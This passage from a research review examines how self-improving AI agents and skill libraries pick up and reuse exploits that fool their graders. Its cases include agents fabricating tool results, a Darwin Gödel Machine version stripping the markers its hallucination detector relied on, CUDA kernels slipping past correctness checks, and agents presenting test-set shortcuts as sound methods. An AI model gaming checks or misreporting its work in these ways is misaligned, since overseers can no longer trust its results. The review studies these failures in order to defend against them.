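| Hard, with an outside check | 30 | 5 | 14% |

The agent exploits equally often in the first two rows, and only its honest success rate changes. That change alone raises the share of saved successes that are exploits from one in seven to a clear majority. If agents exploit more often on harder tasks, the share rises even more steeply.

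The outside check in the last row catches nine exploits in ten and accepts every honest success. That brings the share back to 14%, where it stood on the moderate tasks with no check at all. In general, if h is the rate of honest success, e the rate of exploits and c the fraction of exploits that the check catches, the share is

e(1 − c) / (h + e(1 − c))

When honest success becomes ten times rarer, the check has to let through a tenth as many exploits to keep exploits' share of saved successes the same. On the moderate tasks, the same check would have left 5 exploits among 305 saved successes, or 1.6%.

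The value of c depends on the check being independent. Rerunning the original grader, however many times, gives a c of zero for any exploit that works reliably. Real checks also reject some honest solutions. If the outside check rejected six of the 30 honest successes on the hard tasks, exploits would make up 5 of the remaining 29 successes, or 17%.

Agents often practise on hard tasks because they learn little from tasks they already do well. Before training, Zhang and colleagues gave a different, faster model eight attempts at each new CodeWorld task, and it failed all eight on about 83% of the usable tasks. The tasks in the hard row are therefore not unusually hard.

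The way a system chooses its practice tasks can add to the effect. Zhang and colleagues set aside 20% of attempts for tasks the model has never solved. Once the model solves a task, the task moves to a pool that gets 60% of attempts and favours tasks the model solves about a quarter of the time. An exploit also counts as a success, so a single lucky one could move a task into this pool and give the model more chances to repeat the exploit.

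These are shares of saved successes, which can differ from shares of skills in use. An editor might merge 50 exploits into one skill or write 50 different ones. The merged skill would look harmless in a count of the library because it would count only once, but a general trick such as "look for a leftover copy of the code" could apply to far more tasks than any single honest solution.

### How stored successes come back

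The fourth premise holds almost by design, because the purpose of a skill library is reuse. *Do Self-Evolving Skills Generalize to Held-Out Tasks?* (2026) describes a procedure in which the system freezes one version of a skill at the end of practice and the agent loads that version on every test task. Validation tasks can guide the choice of version. But like the hidden purchases in the web shop, they help little against an exploit if the same grader scores them.

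A bad skill could do little damage if the system often reviewed its library. According to *Skill-V* (2026), existing systems mostly respond to a failure by adding a skill and seldom revisit the ones they already have. In the web shop, a failed purchase might lead the editor to add a skill for "difficult checkouts" and leave the one-line `place_order` in the library.

Jiang and colleagues warn that skill libraries without human oversight or robust verification can build up "skill debt", by analogy with shortcuts in a codebase that someone has to fix later. They cite SkillsBench, a benchmark on which agents with self-written skills did 1.3 percentage points worse on average than agents without skills. Only one of the five configurations improved. This is evidence that unchecked skills can do harm, but it doesn't show that exploits caused the loss, since vague or mistaken instructions would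 have the same effect.

A library with many exploits might still do little harm if the agent rarely loads them, so the share of exploits in the library is not a reliable measure of how often the agent uses exploits on later tasks.

### Whether later tasks expose a false skill

The main objection to the argument is that practice provides its own outside check, because later tasks depend on the results of earlier ones and so expose false skills. Suppose the agent "buys" a kettle with the one-line skill, and its next task is to track the delivery. The agent fails because there is no order to track, and that failure ought to count against the skill.

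An OpenAI agent that played Minecraft is a good test of this, because nearly every item in the game depends on an earlier one. A player needs wood to make a crafting table, the table to make a wooden pickaxe, and that pickaxe to mine stone for a better one. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022), the agent first learned to imitate people from about 70,000 hours of online video, and reinforcement learning then trained it to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes. It earned rewards for items along the way, such as 1 point for a crafting table, 1 for a wooden pickaxe and 4 for an iron pickaxe.

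Dharna and colleagues describe a glitch that interfered with this training. If a player clicks on an item in the game's recipe book and closes the inventory at the right moment, the item appears in the inventory although the player never made it. The item is useless, and the game doesn't record it as crafted, but the reward function counted it as obtained. The agent learned to collect the point for a crafting table this way, which left it without a real table on which to make a pickaxe.

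Over a whole game, the trick earns less than building a real table. Both tables earn 1 point, but the real one also leads to a wooden pickaxe (1 point), enough stone for its full reward (1), a stone pickaxe (1) and iron ore (up to 4). An agent that can make real tools therefore loses at least 7 points by settling for the phantom table.

Whether this loss corrected the behaviour depended on which model training started from. The glitch didn't take hold in a run that began with a model given extra training on videos of the early game, in which people repeatedly make tables and simple tools. The researchers attribute this to the model's already strong habits of real crafting. Once an agent often reaches the later rewards, a phantom table noticeably lowers its total score, even if it finds the glitch again. The agent in that run went on to make iron pickaxes in more than 80% of games and a diamond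 pickaxe in 2.5%.

In another run, which started from the general model without the extra training, the dependence on real tables didn't remove the exploit. An agent that seldom gets as far as a pickaxe loses little from a phantom table, because it wouldn't have earned the later rewards anyway. Dharna and colleagues give this as the main reason the run failed to learn even the steps needed for a pickaxe.

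*Video PreTraining (VPT)*, the original paper, gives a different account of that run. It says the agent learned everything up to mining iron ore and making furnaces, but failed to smelt the ore because the starting model was so unlikely to try it. Mining iron ore takes a stone pickaxe, so the agent must have made some real tools. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, and the glitch explanation is a hypothesis that the researchers did not test separately. A phantom furnace would also earn the reward for making a furnace but smelt nothing, which is consistent with the agent getting stuck at smelting, though neither account mentions this possibility.

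For later rewards to correct an early exploit, the agent must also remember how to reach them. In the successful run, a penalty for moving too far from the starting model protected skills that the agent was not yet using. Without the penalty, the agent got no further than logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables.

Skill libraries often lack the link between early and late tasks that made correction possible in Minecraft. There, one score covered the whole game, so a phantom table and the missing pickaxe both affected it. In a library, each task usually gets a separate verdict. If the engineers reset the copied shop after every purchase, no later task depends on the order. If they don't reset it and the delivery task fails, the system still has to trace the failure back to `place_order`. A system of the kind that *Skill-V* criticises would more likely write a new skill for tracking deliveries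 instead.

Some exploits would survive even if practice tasks were perfectly linked. In CodeWorld, models copied real, working code, so anything built on top of it would work too. The skill would fail in a later practice task only if there were no leftover copy to find. The objection holds for exploits that produce something fake, provided that later tasks need it and the agent knows an honest way to make it. It is much weaker when the result is genuine and only the method depends on a flaw.

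### Models that rarely exploit

Another objection is that some capable models seldom exploit flaws even when they can. This weakens the second premise, that agents find and use the flaws. But the flaws and the weak grader remain, so practice is protected only while the model continues to behave well.

That protection can be large. If the agent in the invented example exploited on 0.1% of attempts instead of 5%, exploits would fall from 62.5% of saved successes on the hard tasks to about 3%. For many uses that might be good enough without any outside check. But the share of exploits also depends on how often the agent succeeds honestly. On tasks so hard that honest success also drops to 0.1%, half of the saved successes would be exploits. A low exploit rate on tasks the model can do is therefore weak evidence that few exploits will end up in a library built from tasks it usually fails.

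A low rate of exploiting can also rise with further training. At several points during training, Beigi and colleagues asked their coding model whether a given solution was correct, whether the tests would accept it, and what the tests failed to check. The model got better at answering these questions before it began to exploit the tests regularly. Versions that rarely exploited the tests but answered the questions well went on to exploit heavily. Exploiting dropped when the researchers switched the reward to the complete tests, but it came back quickly when they returned to the weak ones. This concern applies mainly to systems that train the model, since an agent with fixed weights would not drift in the same way.

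Sometimes agents don't exploit a flaw only because they haven't explored far enough to find it. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent trained to reach a character called the Oracle, several levels down in the dungeon game NetHack. Training rewarded it for events that a language model rated as progress. The environment recorded success in 40% of games, far more than anyone expected, but the agent never left the first level. It had learned to eat a yellow mold that causes hallucinations, which made nearby monsters appear as random characters. When a monster appeared as the Oracle, the environment counted the task as complete. Earlier methods had not found this exploit in the same environment, and the researchers suspected that theirs did because it explored more deeply.

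A careful model can also pick up exploits from a less careful one, because skill files are easy to share between models. In SkillWeaver, for example, GPT-4o-mini used a library that GPT-4o had built. If one model saves an exploit as a skill, another can repeat it just by following the saved instructions.

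## How an agent can wrongly certify its own success

In a practice loop, the success signal usually comes from a judge model, a user's rating, the agent's own account of the attempt, or a condition written by a model. Researchers have documented false successes from all four sources.

### Success conditions written by a model

An agent that invents its own tasks needs a way to score them, and one option is to have a language model write the test. *CODE-SHARP* (Bornemann, Amadori and Cully, 2026) describes a system that does this for two games and a simulated kitchen. For each new skill, a language model writes a short Python program containing a success condition and a list of skills the agent needs first. The condition for crafting a stone pickaxe, for example, is that the inventory contains at least one. A separate neural network, initially untrained on the game, then learns to play by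 reinforcement learning, and its only rewards come from these programs.

A language-model judge first assesses whether a new program is correct, learnable and different from existing skills. If the program passes, a copy of the network practises the skill, and the system keeps the skill if the success rate rises by more than five percentage points. But the system counts successes using the new program's own success condition. If that condition is wrong, a rising success rate shows only that the network is getting better at satisfying it.

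To find out how often this happened, the researchers paired each skill's generated success condition with one they had verified by hand. They froze the network, ran at least 150 episodes per skill and compared how often each condition was met. In Craftax-Classic, a two-dimensional survival game with crafting and monsters, 9.6% of the generated conditions were wrong, all of them for skills that involved killing creatures. These conditions counted a creature's disappearance as a kill, but the game also removes creatures that are out of the player's view.

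Kills are harder to check than pickaxes. A success condition is checked against only the game's current and previous states, so a pickaxe can be found in the inventory, but a kill must be inferred from what changed. Voyager's critic had the same difficulty. Craftax-Extended, a larger version of the game, keeps a count of monsters killed, which a program can read directly.

The error was fairly limited. The audit found no wrong conditions in the kitchen or in XLand-MiniGrid, a grid world of keys, doors and movable objects. The researchers also scored the trained network on achievements defined by people, so the faulty conditions couldn't inflate the main results. It made iron tools in over 94% of episodes but defeated a zombie in only 13.5%, compared with 97.3% for an older method, ELLM.

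The faulty conditions are a plausible cause of the weak fighting, since the network could earn a reward when a zombie merely went away, but the comparison doesn't prove it. The network also never managed to place a stone, which has nothing to do with monsters, and it beat ELLM at defeating skeletons (7.4% against zero). The audit also can't detect flaws that the frozen network never triggers, though a network that practised for longer might trigger them.

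### Judge models and the agents they reward

Code works well as a test when it can read the state of the world. When a task ends in an email or a written answer, developers often use a judge model instead. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews et al., 2026) reports the results of training an agent against such a judge.

Gaia2 is a benchmark of tasks on a simulated phone with apps such as email, calendar and shopping. For each task, people wrote a reference list of the actions the agent should take that change something, such as sending a message. A verifier compares the agent's actions with this list. Some details, such as which email the agent replied to, have to match exactly. For free text, a language model judges whether the agent's version is equivalent to the reference.

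The researchers used an early version of this verifier as the reward for reinforcement learning. In search tasks, such as finding the city where most of the user's friends live, only the final message to the user counts. The exact checks therefore had little to compare, and the result depended on how the judge read that message. The agent learned to fill its messages with increasingly complicated code-like text, which overwhelmed the judge and produced false passes. The example Froger and colleagues published contains no meaningful information.

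In follow-up experiments, adding a check on message style to the verifier stopped the exploit and prevented further reward hacking. The check is the same for every task and needs no knowledge of the correct answer, because no sensible reply to a user looks like pages of broken code. But it wouldn't catch a wrong answer written in ordinary prose. In Gaia2, the comparison with the reference should catch that, but an agent that makes up its own tasks usually has no reference answer.

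Froger and colleagues first tested the verifier by altering reference solutions with changes they knew would either preserve or break them, and checking its verdicts. They point out that such tests catch only behaviour that someone has anticipated. They then compared the verifier and a simpler judge with human labels on 450 trajectories. The simpler judge received all the actions and criteria in one prompt. Both used Llama 3.3 70B.

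| Verifier | Agreement with human labels | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge model alone | 72% | 53% | 83% |
| Full verifier | 98% | 99% | 95% |

Precision is the share of accepted trajectories that really succeeded, and recall is the share of real successes that the verifier accepted. Nearly half of the trajectories the simple judge accepted from this set were failures, so a library that saved all of them would have contained almost as many failures as successes.

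The full verifier's 99% is good evidence about ordinary attempts, but weaker evidence about an agent that has trained against the verifier. The 450 trajectories came from running various models on the benchmark, so they may not include the strange messages that training produced.

### Judges that rely on a description

A judge can also fail because it reads what an agent wrote about its work instead of the work itself. *ACES* (2023) describes an early example in a system that uses language models to invent programming puzzles. The system chooses a combination of programming skills and asks a generator model for puzzles that require them. A labelling model then decides which skills each puzzle actually involves.

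In preliminary experiments, the generator produced simple, generic puzzles with descriptions that listed all the requested skills, including ones the puzzles didn't need. The labelling model repeated the generator's description instead of analysing the code, according to Dharna and colleagues, who called this label hacking. They reduced it by generating the description separately from the puzzle, without reference to the requested skills.

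The prompt asked for particular skills, and naming them was an easy way for the generator to appear to comply, though nobody had trained it to fool the labeller. The case is relevant to agents whose weights never change because a prompt that states the desired result can be enough to make an agent falsely claim to have reached it.

Saved skills have the same weakness. The one-line `place_order` still has the description "Buy a product in the web shop", so a judge that relies on names and descriptions would approve it. A milder case may have occurred in CODE-SHARP's simulated kitchen, where 4.6% of the skills in the library were exact duplicates. Their descriptions listed different prerequisites that the code didn't implement, and Bornemann and colleagues suspect that this misled the judge. Duplicates do little damage, but a worse skill could be accepted in the same way if its description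 mentioned a safety check that the code lacked.

### Approval from users

Deployed agents can learn from customer ratings, which at least come from outside the agent. But a customer can like a result that the company would reject, or may not know enough to judge it.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, studied agents that remember their past actions and the feedback they received. In one example, a customer-service agent whose memories link refunds with good ratings starts offering refunds to customers who haven't asked for one. In another, a patient has been shot, and a medical agent only offers reassurance and suggests deep breathing. The researchers call this deployment-time reward hacking because it happens while the agent is in use, without any training.

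The main test used 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a set of past experiences and a new request. Seven models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, received the experiences in their prompts, and a judge model and a person assessed their responses. In more than 60% of the cases, the models chose actions that matched past success but harmed the user or the business. None of the models did this without the experiences. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most susceptible and GPT-5 the least.

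The researchers wrote these memories by hand. The result shows that models will follow a misleading record of success, but it doesn't measure how often an agent would build up such a record by itself.

In a smaller experiment, Qwen2.5-72B handled 100 rounds of simulated customer service and was tested on ten requests after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60 and then suddenly got much worse. Shortly before the decline, the agent had refunded an unreasonable request and received a high rating. A single rewarded mistake may therefore be enough to cause such a decline, though the experiment covered only one scenario with simulated customers.

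The two examples are different kinds of failure. In the refund example, the customer's rating is a weak grader because the customer gets the money and the company pays. If the company scored refunds against its own policy, unjustified ones would no longer count as successes, so a skill of "offer a refund" would be an exploit. In the medical example, the earlier ratings might have been fair if those patients were only anxious. Repairing the grader would then change nothing, because the agent would have applied a reasonable procedure to a patient who needed something else, which is closer to overfitting than to an exploit.

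Shao and colleagues also tried telling the models in the prompt that the memories were only for reference and that they had to decide for themselves. The average rate of harmful choices fell from 71.8% to 51.4%, still far above the zero they saw without memories. Skills might be harder to discount than these memories, since a skill file usually contains instructions to follow and may not mention the ratings behind them.

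### The agent's own account

In some practice loops, the only evidence about an attempt is the agent's own summary. An agent that exploits a flaw might leave the exploit out of its summary, but it can also describe the exploit openly and call it a good method.

*BAITBENCH* measures this with agents that write programs to make predictions from tables of data. The agents can see their score on a public test set, and the researchers also score the final program on a hidden one. Each task contains a shortcut that works only on the public set. In one task, several rows come from the same source, such as a user or device, and the same sources appear in the training data and the public set. An agent can raise its public score by looking up the average result for each source instead of learning a pattern that holds for new ones. This doesn't help on the hidden set, which contains only new sources.

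In another task, the public test rows have near-copies in the training data. In the last task, the labels are coin flips, so an honest agent should report that there is nothing to learn.

Two judge models assessed 1,258 runs from seven agents. On average, they classified 57.1% of the runs as reward hacking. Another model then read what the agents had written about their own work in the 681 runs that both judges classified as reward hacking.

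| What the agent wrote | Share of the 681 runs |
|---|---|
| Identified the shortcut and presented it as a successful strategy | 42.7% |
| Mentioned only general concerns about overfitting or generalisation | 33.0% |
| Questioned whether the method was valid | 16.6% |
| Showed no awareness of a problem | 6.8% |
| Left no usable text | 0.9% |

The first figure varies a lot between agents, from 20.6% for Kimi K2.5 to 77.9% for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

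Each agent was asked to end its run with a few sentences on its best approach and why it worked, which is very close to what a skill editor needs. If an editor had made skills from these 681 runs, more than four in ten of the skills could have recommended the shortcut as a technique, for example "use the average for each user". The description would be accurate, and the score on the public test would really have improved. Only about one run in six contained a clear doubt that could have given the editor a reason to reject it. The agents might have been more careful if they had been writing skills for later use.

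In half the runs, the agent was told only to get the best score, so an agent that reported a good score as a success was arguably following its instructions. In the other half, the agent was also told not to rely on leaks or duplicates and to report any it suspected. The added instructions reduced the rate of reward hacking from 60.2% to 54.0%.

The rule had a larger effect on how honestly the agents described their solutions. In matched runs where the agent hacked both with and without the rule, the rule reduced the share that presented the shortcut as a success from 55.5% to 36.6% and raised the share that questioned its validity from 9.7% to 26.5%.

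An agent's own flags are still useful for a skill library, since an editor can discard any flagged attempt. But almost three-quarters of the exploits would have reached the editor without a clear warning. Asking agents to label every experiment as valid, invalid or unsure didn't lower the hacking rate. Among runs with at least one recorded experiment, the rate was 56.3% with the labels and 55.6% without them.

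### Honest errors and optimisation against the judge

A judge's mistakes do more harm when an agent can learn to exploit them, even if the initial error rate is the same. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts 1% of failed purchases in the web shop. If its mistakes are scattered, such as a misread price or an unclear screenshot, about one failure in a hundred leads to a bad skill. But if it always accepts one particular kind of failure, which makes up 1% of failures at first, an agent rewarded for success can learn to fail that way every time, so that the same judge accepts all of its failures.

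In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested whether they could predict which mistake an agent would learn to exploit. They trained a small language model on maths problems, and its only reward was the verdict of a judge model that compared each answer with the correct one. Earlier research had found that such judges sometimes accept answers with no mathematical content, such as a bare claim to be correct.

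Before training, the researchers measured how often each judge accepted 14 kinds of non-answer and how often the model produced them. They combined the two into a score called exposure:

exposure = N × p × FPR

N is the number of responses in each training step (256 in the experiments). The propensity, p, is the share of responses that use a particular trick, and the false-positive rate, FPR, is how often the judge accepts it. Exposure is therefore the number of times per step that the trick would earn a reward at the start of training.

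Suppose the model uses a trick in 4% of responses and the judge accepts it 60% of the time. Its exposure is 256 × 0.04 × 0.6, or about 6.1. If the model uses a second trick in only 0.3% of responses and the judge accepts it 90% of the time, that trick's exposure is about 0.7. The model will probably exploit the first trick before the second, although the second is more likely to fool the judge.

The model learned to exploit its judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, as predicted, it first exploited the trick with the highest exposure. The trick that the judge accepted most often came first in only six.

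A judge's general accuracy was a poor predictor of whether the model would exploit it. One judge was 97.9% accurate, yet the model exploited it in all three runs on hard problems. The model exploited a closely related judge in only one run of three, though that judge was less accurate, at 93.3%. Another judge accepted each trick on at most 0.4% of problems, and the model never exploited it.

All the exploitation happened on hard problems, where the original model was right about 17% of the time. On easy problems it was right about 76% of the time, so an exploit would have added little to its reward. This agrees with the earlier arithmetic, in which exploits make up a larger share of successes when genuine successes are rare.

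Blocking a trick helped only briefly. In two runs, the researchers added a rule that rejected the first trick the model had exploited. This delayed the exploitation by only 10 training steps in one run and 20 in the other, out of 300, before the model switched to a different trick. A fix like the style check in Gaia2 might last longer because it rejects a broad class of messages, but a training run that ends without another exploit doesn't prove that none is left.

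These experiments used one small model, which produced the tricks in only 19 of 174,760 responses before fine-tuning. The researchers therefore planted the tricks through fine-tuning, replacing about a quarter of the training examples in the main runs. Control runs without planted tricks showed no exploitation. The study is good evidence about which flaw a model will exploit first, but not about how soon an ordinary model would find one.

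A skill library may save a trick after one accepted attempt, whereas in the main runs a trick had earned at least 234 rewards before it took hold. However, an agent with fixed weights doesn't become more likely to try a trick until a saved skill includes it. In both settings, it makes sense to test a judge on the failures that the agent tends to produce, as well as on a general set of examples.

### What a second model would catch

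Whether adding a second judge model prevents an agent from wrongly certifying its own success depends mostly on the information that model receives and whether it makes the same mistakes as the first.

| False success | A second model would probably catch it if | It would probably miss it if |
|---|---|---|
| A vanished creature counts as a kill | It thinks of other reasons for a creature to vanish | It makes the same assumption as the model that wrote the condition |
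| Code-like text passes as an answer | It checks whether the message answers the question | The same kind of text confuses it too |
| A description claims more than the code does | It reads the code without the description | It reads the description first and repeats it |
| A refund earns a good rating | It knows the company's refund policy | It is asked only whether the customer will be happy |
| A shortcut raises the public score | It sees the score on a hidden test | It sees only the public score and a confident summary |

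CODE-SHARP had a judge check the success conditions, but the judge missed that they treated a creature's disappearance as a kill, even though creatures can vanish for other reasons. The judge and the model that wrote the conditions both had the game's source code, and in the Craftax-Classic experiments the same model did both jobs. A different model might have noticed the error. The researchers found it by comparing the conditions with ones they had verified by hand.

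Different judge models can make very different mistakes. In the experiments by Lyu and colleagues, one judge accepted a particular non-answer on 63% of problems, while a closely related judge accepted it on 13%. A larger and newer model accepted it on almost 85%, so a bigger judge isn't necessarily safer. Requiring two judges to agree would block many tricks that fool only one of them. But if an agent trains against both, training rewards tricks that fool both, so the false-positive rate that matters is how often both accept the same wrong answer.

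The question a model is asked also matters. In tests by Shao and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the agent most easily misled by its memories, but it was also the judge they used to identify harmful responses. A model can apparently recognise a bad refund when asked to assess it, even if it would have offered the same refund with a history of good ratings in its prompt. This suggests that a second model checking the agent's work should see the request and the response but not the record of past success.

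The judges in *BAITBENCH* had unusually good evidence, because they could read the trajectory and see the hidden test score. They agreed with each other on 93.6% of runs, but each judge matched the human label on 19 of the 25 cases that people also labelled. The researchers deliberately picked difficult cases for this comparison, so accuracy on typical runs is probably higher.

A model that reviews a saved skill often has much less evidence to work with. In 272 of the 681 hacking runs, neither judge classified the exploit as directly visible in the submitted code. On the coin-flip task, where an agent could try many programs and keep the one that scored highest by luck, the judges relied on the trajectory in every case. The winning program can look completely normal, so a second model that receives only the skill file may have nothing suspicious to find. Some researchers have built verifiers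 for skills without known answers, which must rely on other evidence.

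## Reported cases of learning systems exploiting their environment or grader

The cases closest to an exploitative skill come from systems that save and build on something slightly different from a skill, such as a version of an agent's own code, a fast GPU program or a prompt. Some older cases involve a trained network with no saved files. In each case, it matters whether the system only found the exploit, also stored it, or went on to reuse it.

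### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that improves by editing its own program. It starts as a language model with two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. In each round, the system picks a version of the agent from an archive. That version studies the logs of its own test runs and proposes a new feature, which the system turns into a task. The version then adds the feature to its own code. The system scores the new version on a coding benchmark and keeps it if it still runs and can still edit code. The model's weights never change, so everything the agent learns is in files, as in a skill library.

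In the main experiment, 80 rounds raised the agent's score on SWE-bench from 20% to 50%. Exploits are unlikely to explain most of that gain, because the best version also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, a benchmark the run never used, compared with 14.2% for the starting agent.

The exploit turned up in a separate run of 150 rounds, where the goal was to stop the agent from inventing tool use. When its input gets very long, the model behind the agent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sometimes writes out a tool call and its result as ordinary text without running the tool. In one example it wrote that six tests had passed when it had run none. The researchers scored each version of the agent on three SWE-bench tasks. A version earned up to 1 point per task for avoiding invented tool use, and up to 2 if it also used real tools every time it called the model. To detect invented calls, the agent's program wrote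 special markers into its log whenever a tool really ran. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating the log.

Version 96 made real progress and scored 1.67 out of 2, the second-highest score in the run. Its ancestors had improved the logging so that the agent could recognise invented tool calls more reliably, then tried several remedies, such as deleting a call from the text if no tool had run.

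Version 114 scored a perfect 2 after two modifications. It had changed how the agent recorded its tool use, which removed the markers the detector relied on but left the underlying problem in place. A larger test would not have exposed this, because the markers would have been missing on every task.

The researchers had hidden the checking code from the agent in this run, so version 114 bypassed a check it could not read, though its instructions not to change the markers gave it a clue. Zhang and colleagues found that this kind of hacking happened more often when they left the checking code visible. Hiding the code therefore seems to help, but they give no rates that would show how much.

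It's unclear whether the agent meant to cheat. In its comments, the agent described the change as a more structured way to record tool calls, which is a reasonable thing for a programmer to do. A reviewer who didn't know about the detector might well have approved it. But the edit broke an explicit instruction. It would also fail the counterfactual test, because a detector that recognised the new format would presumably lower the score.

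Version 114 appears in the run's published archive, but Zhang and colleagues don't report whether any later version descended from it. The system is more likely to pick a version as a parent if it has a high score and few descendants, as a new version with a perfect score does. If the version numbers follow the order of creation, about 36 rounds remained in which version 114 could have been picked.

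In the main experiment, version 24 introduced a better editing command, and many later versions built on it. An exploit stored at that point could have spread as widely.

### The AI CUDA Engineer

A CUDA kernel is a small program that runs on a graphics chip, and faster kernels make AI models cheaper to run. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the Japanese company Sakana AI that writes kernels automatically. The system practised on the 250 tasks of KernelBench, each of which gives an operation written in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library. Several language models proposed kernels for each one. To succeed, a kernel had to match PyTorch's output within a small tolerance, and its score was how many times faster it ran than the PyTorch version.

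The system reuses successful kernels in two ways. While working on a task, it shows the models up to five kernels that passed the check, ordered from slowest to fastest. After the task, it stores the task's kernels in what the company calls an innovation archive. For a new task, it finds similar archived operations and adds their kernels to the prompt. The archive is very similar to a skill library, but it stores kernels instead of skills.

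Sakana released an archive of 30,615 kernels and counted 17,481 of them as correct. The company had also inspected its best kernels for exploits. But an outside Twitter user tested the kernels and found that the system had been cheating. It had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code that let some kernels avoid the correctness check.

Lange and colleagues reported the exploit in "a small percentage of cases", but the company's description of the problem later became broader. Sakana wrote of "a number of cases" in a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, and added that the system could find other exploits in the benchmark's tasks. It apologised to readers and promised to revise the results.

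Neither account explains the memory exploit in detail. It may resemble a common trick listed in Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, in which a kernel does nothing and the evaluation code reads the kernel's output from reused memory. The list also includes writing a real kernel but never calling it, and calling an existing library instead of writing a kernel.

Later in 2025 the company published a new version of the system and a stricter benchmark. In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran the new system on 200 of the original tasks and got an average speedup of 3.13 times. After they removed the 88 tasks they considered contaminated, the average fell to 1.49. If both figures are simple averages over tasks, the speedup on the removed tasks averaged about 5.2.

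That drop overstates how much the system cheated, because a task could be contaminated for quite different reasons. Two of the kernels that the researchers published as examples show this:

| Task | Measured speedup | What the kernel does | With a better task or baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply a matrix by a diagonal matrix | 51 times | Uses a shortcut that is mathematically sound | Still correct, but much less impressive |
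| Convolution followed by several steps, including a softmax | 124 times | Returns a value that doesn't depend on the input | Wrong |

In the diagonal task, the PyTorch baseline was needlessly slow, so any competent kernel would have beaten it easily. This inflated the kernel's score, but the kernel is still correct and worth saving.

The convolution task applies a softmax, which turns a list of numbers into shares that add up to 1, to a list with only one entry. The result is always 1, so the kernel's constant answer is right for the task as written. It would be wrong for any realistic version, in which the list has more than one entry. The kernel still contains long loops that compute the convolution, but it doesn't use their result. Someone skimming the file would see a lot of plausible code, although a comment near the end explains the shortcut.

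These problems also affected the original results. The 2025 report on the AI CUDA Engineer highlighted four optimised kernels for combined operations, with speedups of 7 to 85 times, but the company later listed the tasks for all four as contaminated. The report's main figure, a median speedup of 1.52 times on tasks where the system at least matched PyTorch, is less vulnerable to these problems because a few very high values barely change a median.

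Some exploiting kernels very probably entered the archive, because kernels counted as correct if they passed the check. There is no record of the system retrieving one for a new task, but retrieval did affect what it wrote. On 15 operations it had failed to translate, examples from the archive led to six working kernels, three of them extremely slow.

In a test on six other tasks, the system usually did best with examples of basic kernels and worse with examples of heavily optimised ones. This might limit how far an exploit spreads, if a trick tuned to one task is hard to adapt to another. But the evidence is weak, partly because the company later excluded four of the six tasks.

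### Evolutionary search with loose verifiers

The AI CUDA Engineer is one of a family of systems that improve programs through evolutionary search. A language model writes variations on a program, an evaluator scores them, and the best ones go into the prompt for the next variations. Because these systems are designed to store and reuse high-scoring programs, an exploit that scores well should persist and influence later programs, at least until someone fixes the evaluator.

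FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system, was an early example. It found new solutions to the cap set problem, where the goal is to find the largest set of points in a many-dimensional grid with no three on a line. It also produced exploits, which Alex Novikov, a member of the team, described to Dharna and colleagues. Some programs altered their own inputs. Others returned the wrong type of number, or a list of identical values that triggered an edge case in the scoring code. One found the correct answer in the computer's memory and changed it to something easier to match.

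Novikov thinks that running a model's code to judge its correctness is particularly prone to exploitation, because the code can interfere with the program that judges it. His first-hand account establishes that the search found exploits, but not how often it found them or how long they lasted.

AlphaEvolve, FunSearch's successor, had a similar problem. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) used it on 67 mathematical problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* and noticed what they call a "cheating phenomenon". One cause was an evaluator that checked a condition at a limited number of points when the condition had to hold everywhere. Another was the use of cheap, unreliable language models in the set-up.

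A made-up example shows how the first of these works. Suppose a problem asks for a function that is never negative, and the evaluator checks it at x = 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. The function

f(x) = (x − 0.05)² − 0.001

passes, because its value is 0.0015 at both 0 and 0.1 and larger at all the other points. At x = 0.05 its value is −0.001, so it breaks the rule. A finer grid would catch this function, but the search could then find one with a narrower dip. A proof that the function is never negative would end the contest.

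AlphaEvolve's usual method could make such an error persist. Most of its programs search for a mathematical object rather than writing one down directly. They start from the best object found so far, and the evaluator scores them on how much they improve it. If that object is fake, every later program starts from it, and a program that finds the true optimum may score as no improvement at all. Georgiev and colleagues don't describe a run in which this happened, but the risk follows fairly directly from the method.

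Unlike the owners of a web shop, mathematicians can check the final object without trusting the evaluator. For one problem, the researchers asked a second AI system to derive a formula for the size of AlphaEvolve's constructions and compared the formula with the sizes they had measured. In one case they also obtained a proof that a computer had checked line by line. Such a check is independent of the signal used in the search and would reject a fake regardless of its score.

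Most users still have to start by writing their own evaluator. *ThetaEvolve* (2025), which builds on an open-source version of the method, tells users to design an "unhackable evaluator" by hand and to handle corner cases carefully. This is good advice, but it depends on the designer foreseeing those cases.

A less demanding safeguard is to check results on a second metric that the search doesn't use. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), researchers used AlphaEvolve to design probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal state. They compared the score from a short initial run with results on held-out metrics. Where the held-out results lagged, they looked for the cause before starting a longer run. The paper doesn't report an exploit, and ordinary overfitting would produce the same gap. Still, engineers can use the comparison to decide where to look while there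 is little in the archive to clean up.

### Archives that filled with false successes

The Rainbow Teaming paper gives the clearest account of false successes accumulating. Its system searches for prompts that make a language model give unsafe answers, so that developers can fix the weakness. It keeps an archive of varied attack prompts and alters them to create new ones. In the first version, a classifier rated how likely each answer was to be unsafe, and the search kept the prompts with the highest ratings.

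Mikayel Samvelyan, who worked on the project, told Dharna and colleagues that some of the prompts fooled the classifier as well as the target model. The classifier began labeling safe answers as unsafe, so the search favored the prompts that caused this, and the archive filled with attacks that didn't work. The team switched to a judge that compares answers with each other, which was harder to fool.

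This account covers more of the chain than most. Nobody planted the exploit, the system stored it many times, and the search, which generates new prompts from high-scoring stored ones, would have built on the false successes. However, the account is a recollection without numbers. The reuse also took place within a single search, and no later agent loaded one of the prompts to do a task.

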